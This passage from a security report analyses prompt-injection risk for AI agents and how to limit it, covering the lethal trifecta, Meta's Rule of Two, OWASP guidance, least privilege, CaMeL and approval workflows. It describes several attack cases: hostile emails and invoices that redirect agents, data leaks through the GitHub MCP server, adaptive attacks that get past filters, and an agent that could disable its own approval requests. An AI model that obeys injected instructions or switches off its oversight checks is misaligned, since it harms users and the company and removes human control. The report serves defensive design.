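If *p* is 2%, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

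Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show that real attempts are not independent. The measured rates below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from applying the formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for a hundred. A likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that attempts always fail against half of all targets and succeed 4% of the time against the other half. The average is still 2%, but after 50 attempts on each target an attacker would have succeeded against only about 44% of them, rather than the 64% the formula gives, because more attempts don't help against the first half.

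Repeating the same text also raises the attacker's chance of success by less than the formula predicts, because a model that ignored it once will probably ignore it again. The chance can rise faster than predicted if each failure reveals something useful, such as which wording the model refused. It can also drop to zero if the company notices the attempts and blocks the account.

An attacker can instead send one email to each of 50 companies. If the companies all use the same assistant, a text that fools it at one will probably fool it at many others, and one that fails may fail at all 50.

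## Rules for limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Nobody can promise that a model will resist every injection, so a company also has to decide what a hijacked agent could do. Two short rules help developers spot dangerous combinations of permissions before release.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can leak data to anyone whose text it reads. Removing any one prevents the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent or no way to collect the data.

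One product can supply all three parts of the trifecta. GitHub's official MCP server let an agent read problem reports that anyone could file, open private repositories and propose code changes that exposed what it had found. Users can also create the trifecta by accident when they connect an assistant to their email with one tool and to company files with another. Each tool's maker may have secured its own product, but it can't control what users connect that product to.

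Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this problem. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route through which data could leak, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

The trifecta covers only data theft. A hijacked agent can delete a database or pay a false invoice without sending any private data to the attacker.

### The Rule of Two

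Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adds the power to change things. It concerns three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy text.
- **B:** the agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in one session, which lasts until the agent starts again with an empty input. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or from another reliable check.

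Meta's example is an imaginary Email-Bot that reads its owner's inbox and sends replies. An attacker could send a spam email telling the bot to forward them the inbox. The developer could remove A by letting the bot read only mail from trusted senders, but the bot would then ignore every new customer, and an attacker could still write from a friend's hacked account. To remove B, the developer would have to keep the bot away from the real inbox, so the bot would be useful only for testing. Restricting C would probably annoy most people least, and the developer could do it by letting the bot send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

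An agent can also give up a property partway through a task. For example, it might search the web, then have its outside communication switched off by the software before it opens internal files. The software must not switch communication back on in the same session, because the text from the web is still in the agent's input.

Starting a new session doesn't always remove that text. Suppose an agent that reads web pages saves a summary containing a hostile instruction, and another agent with access to live systems opens the summary the next day. The second agent appears to have only B and C, but the summary it reads includes an outsider's words. Developers should treat such a summary as outside text even though the company's own agent wrote it.

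The table applies both rules to typical versions of the four deployments.

| Deployment | Outside text | Private data or sensitive systems | Ways to send data out or change things | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot with product pages only | From any visitor | None | Replies to the visitor | Incomplete | Within the limit |
| Internal assistant | From emails, shared files and links | The employee's mail and files | Image addresses and generated files | Complete | Over the limit |
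| Helpdesk agent that resets credentials | From people it can't identify | The account system | Reset links and new passwords | Incomplete if it can't read account data | Over the limit |
| Write agent that reads outside text | From emails, tickets or web pages | Live databases or code | Changes and deletions | Complete only if it can read private data and send it out | Over the limit |
| Write agent that reads only staff text | None, unless an attacker gets into a staff account | Live databases or code | Changes and deletions | Incomplete | Within the limit |

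The rules lead to different conclusions about a helpdesk agent that can reset a password but can't read the account. The agent has no private data to leak, but by resetting the password it can give a stranger control of someone else's messages.

Meta published its rule about five months before it launched the support assistant that the Instagram thieves used. That assistant had all three properties, so under the rule it needed a person's approval or another reliable check. Comparing the new email address with the one on the account would have been such a check, but Meta said the system didn't do this.

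### Can an agent do harm without private data?

Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison, who otherwise liked the rule a lot, objected that an agent with A and C can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B can therefore change only things that don't matter much, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

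This answers Willison's objection, but developers still have to decide which systems are sensitive, and can easily get it wrong. A shop might not count its Slack workspace as sensitive, although Kaya and colleagues got a test chatbot to post a malicious link to the whole company there. The risk is harder to spot with Lenovo's chatbot Lena, because the attack used the login of the support agent who opened the chat and could have worked even if Lena's own permissions were harmless. Developers should also consider which people and programs will act on what the agent writes.

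Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent what it calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. But some false answers are expensive. If a hostile invoice makes an assistant give the wrong bank account for a supplier, an employee may send money there, even though the assistant changed nothing itself.

### Advice from the NCSC and OWASP

In his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C considers it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. He recommends that a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. This principle came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X.

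This principle is stricter than the Rule of Two. In Cato's Jira attack, Claude would have had only the customer's access while it read the customer's ticket, so it couldn't have opened anyone else's. A stranger who can't log in has no right to choose where a reset link goes, so a helpdesk agent serving that stranger couldn't choose either. But the principle would also stop an assistant from checking an employee's calendar while it answers a customer's request for a meeting, which is the kind of task people want an assistant for.

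David C also advises companies to log failed tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their wording, so failed calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. He warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also warns against any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of security risks, updated its list for language-model applications in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection ranked first for the third year running. "Excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place in the 2025 edition to third.

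OWASP (2026) checked its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents for this edition. Michael Bargury of Zenity says in the announcement that the opinions and incidents agreed most clearly on excessive agency. That agreement seems a better guide to where a company should start than prompt injection's top ranking, because prompt injection has relatively few recorded incidents. Reducing an agent's permissions also limits accidents, such as the deletion of Replit's customer database.

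*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces OWASP's separate list for agents as a response to real incidents. It cites Amazon Q as an example of agents turning legitimate tools to destructive ends. That overstates what happened, because the hostile instruction never reached the assistant. The accompanying advice is sounder. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises its main principle, "least agency", as giving agents only the independence they need for safe, limited tasks.

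Filters are a poor substitute for limits on what an agent can do. Willison reported tests of twelve defences in which attackers who adapted their wording got past four filters, including Meta's Prompt Guard, 71–94% of the time, compared with 0–26% for fixed attacks.

### Least privilege

An agent that answers questions about deliveries should be able to read delivery records and nothing else, and its access key can enforce this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. A company therefore also needs to know who the agent is acting for and what task it is doing.

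OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has a "logged out mode" in which the agent can use websites but not the user's accounts. A hostile page could still mislead the agent, but couldn't make it read the user's mail. The mode also prevents the agent from doing tasks that need an account, such as reordering groceries or changing a booking. When the browser came out in October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended the logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

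Coding agents need similar limits. In 2026 Willison endorsed advice to run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict their network access and keep login keys and cloud credentials away from them. Programmers who follow this advice have to set up the sandbox and do some jobs themselves, such as releasing the finished software.

Limited permissions make an agent less useful for unusual requests. An agent that can't look up an old order, for example, can't explain why the customer received the wrong item. Someone has to decide whether to give it more access, and a busy administrator may give it far too much to avoid being asked again. A company can reduce that temptation by making extra access expire when the task ends.

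### Deterministic checks

Least privilege determines which tools an agent has, and deterministic checks limit how it can use them. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that the software receiving a request, not the model, decide whether to allow it.

If a shop's agent can issue refunds, the payment software could accept only refunds to the card that paid for the order, up to $50 and once per order. An attacker might still persuade the model to refund an order that arrived in perfect condition, but would have to buy something first, couldn't send the money to another card and couldn't take more than $50 per order. The shop could also set a daily limit on total refunds.

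These rules would block some honest customers, such as one whose card has expired or whose broken item cost $80, and employees would have to handle those cases. Someone would also have to keep the rules up to date, and mistakes are easy to make. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's list of trusted sites, which was also a deterministic check.

Checks work best for rules precise enough for software to test, such as "Send reset codes only to an address already on the account." A rule like "Don't send colleagues anything misleading" is hard to enforce this way, so an agent that writes messages in an employee's name will always have some room to do harm.

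### Separating reading from acting

A developer can have a model with no tools read outside text, and keep that text away from the model that has tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL is a design of this kind. Willison considered it a promising exception to the "alarmingly little progress" he had seen on prompt injection since 2022.

Suppose an employee writes: "Send Priya the report that the customer asked for in her last email." A system like CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

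1. The main model sees the employee's request but not the email. It writes a short program to find the email, get the report's name from it, find the file and send it to Priya.

2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the name of the report.

3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of information came from. It knows that the recipient came from the employee and the report's name from an outsider.

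4. Before sending the file, the software checks whether its rules allow an outsider's text to choose that file.

A hostile email can't add a recipient or an extra step, because the main model wrote the program without seeing the email. But the attacker can still name the wrong report. If the attacker asks for "salaries" and the rules allow it, Priya will receive the salary file, so the design still needs well-chosen rules.

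The main drawback of this design is that it makes the agent less flexible. Employees often want an agent to read something and decide what to do next, as when a customer's email lists five problems that need different solutions. A program written in advance can't easily handle that. The design also takes more work to build, and someone who connects ready-made tools to a chatbot can't add it afterwards.

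### Human approval

Meta lets an agent have all three properties if a person approves its actions. Approval is attractive because the agent keeps its abilities and the company doesn't have to predict every attack. It works well if the person is asked rarely, sees exactly what will happen and knows enough to judge it.

People who get too many approval requests may stop reading them. Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways its rule can fail, but gives no figures for how often this happens. An example with invented figures shows why it is likely. Suppose an agent asks an employee for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 10,000 is hostile. Checking each request for 15 seconds would take 50 minutes a day, and a hostile one would appear about every 50 working days, by which time few people would still be reading carefully.

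Even a careful person can be misled. Sotiropoulos and colleagues list a separate risk that polished explanations will persuade people to approve harmful actions. Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks* describes an OWASP scenario in which a finance assistant reads a hostile invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's account. The finance manager trusts the assistant's explanation and approves the payment.

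Auth0's remedy is its own product, which holds the action until a person approves it through a separate channel. This helps confirm that the manager approved the payment, but the manager in this scenario would have approved it anyway. The approval screen should instead show the supplier's old and new account numbers, taken directly from the company's records, with an instruction to phone the supplier on a number already on file.

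Watching an agent work is no easier than approving its requests. ChatGPT Atlas was supposed to have a "watch mode" that paused the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked at another tab. When Willison tried it on GitHub and an online bank, the agent kept going after he switched to another application. He tested it only briefly, in the browser's first days, and thought the mode sounded reasonable in theory. He worried more about the logged-in mode because it leaves security decisions to users, which he considers an unfair burden on almost anyone.

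Software can also approve the agent's actions. In 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for several of its paid plans. In this mode, a classifier can allow or block the agent's commands. This avoids relying on human reviewers, who can get bored, but the classifier can be wrong. In one attack that Willison describes, the classifier let a malicious program start, then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it.

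For most companies, the sensible compromise is to require a person's approval only for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as paying a new account or deleting a table. An agent could then file and label documents without asking. The agent also must not be able to turn off the approval requests, which the agent in the AgentForger attack could do.

### A worked comparison of losses

A company can use rough estimates to decide where these limits would save the most money. The figures below are invented. Expected loss is again attempts × success rate × loss per success.

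| Deployment | Attempts per year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 10,000 | 5% | $10 | $5,000 |
| Internal assistant | 50 | 4% | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Helpdesk agent | 2,000 | 2% | $2,000 | $80,000 |
| Write agent | 20 | 5% | $500,000 | $500,000 |

The public chatbot has the smallest expected loss, even though it has by far the most successful attacks, at 500 a year. The expected loss is largest for the agent with write access, which has one successful attack a year.

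Suppose the helpdesk agent can also reset administrators' passwords, which raises the loss per success from $2,000 to $50,000. The model is no easier to fool than before, but the agent's expected loss rises to 2,000 × 2% × $50,000, or $2 million, which moves it from third place to first.

To get back to $80,000 by improving the model alone, the company would have to cut the success rate from 2% to 0.08%. It could get the same result in an afternoon by removing the permission to reset administrators.

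The $2 million total applies only if every successful attacker takes over an administrator's account. If only four of the 40 successful attacks did so and the other 36 still cost $2,000 each, the total would be $272,000. The helpdesk agent would stay in third place, although its expected loss would more than triple.

The write agent might instead meet a tenth as much outside text as in the original figures, perhaps because the company has stopped it from reading customers' emails. If the number of attempts falls in proportion and the other original figures stay the same, there are two attempts a year. A successful attack would still cost $500,000, but the expected loss is 2 × 5% × $500,000, or $50,000 a year. The write agent drops from first place to third, behind the internal assistant and the helpdesk agent.

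Averages also don't show how much losses vary from year to year. The public chatbot would lose about $5,000 every year. If attempts are independent, the write agent has about a 36% chance of a year with no loss when it faces 20 attempts, and about a 90% chance when it faces two. A small company that could easily absorb $5,000 might not survive losing $500,000 at once, so it may reasonably spend more on protecting the write agent than the expected loss alone would justify.
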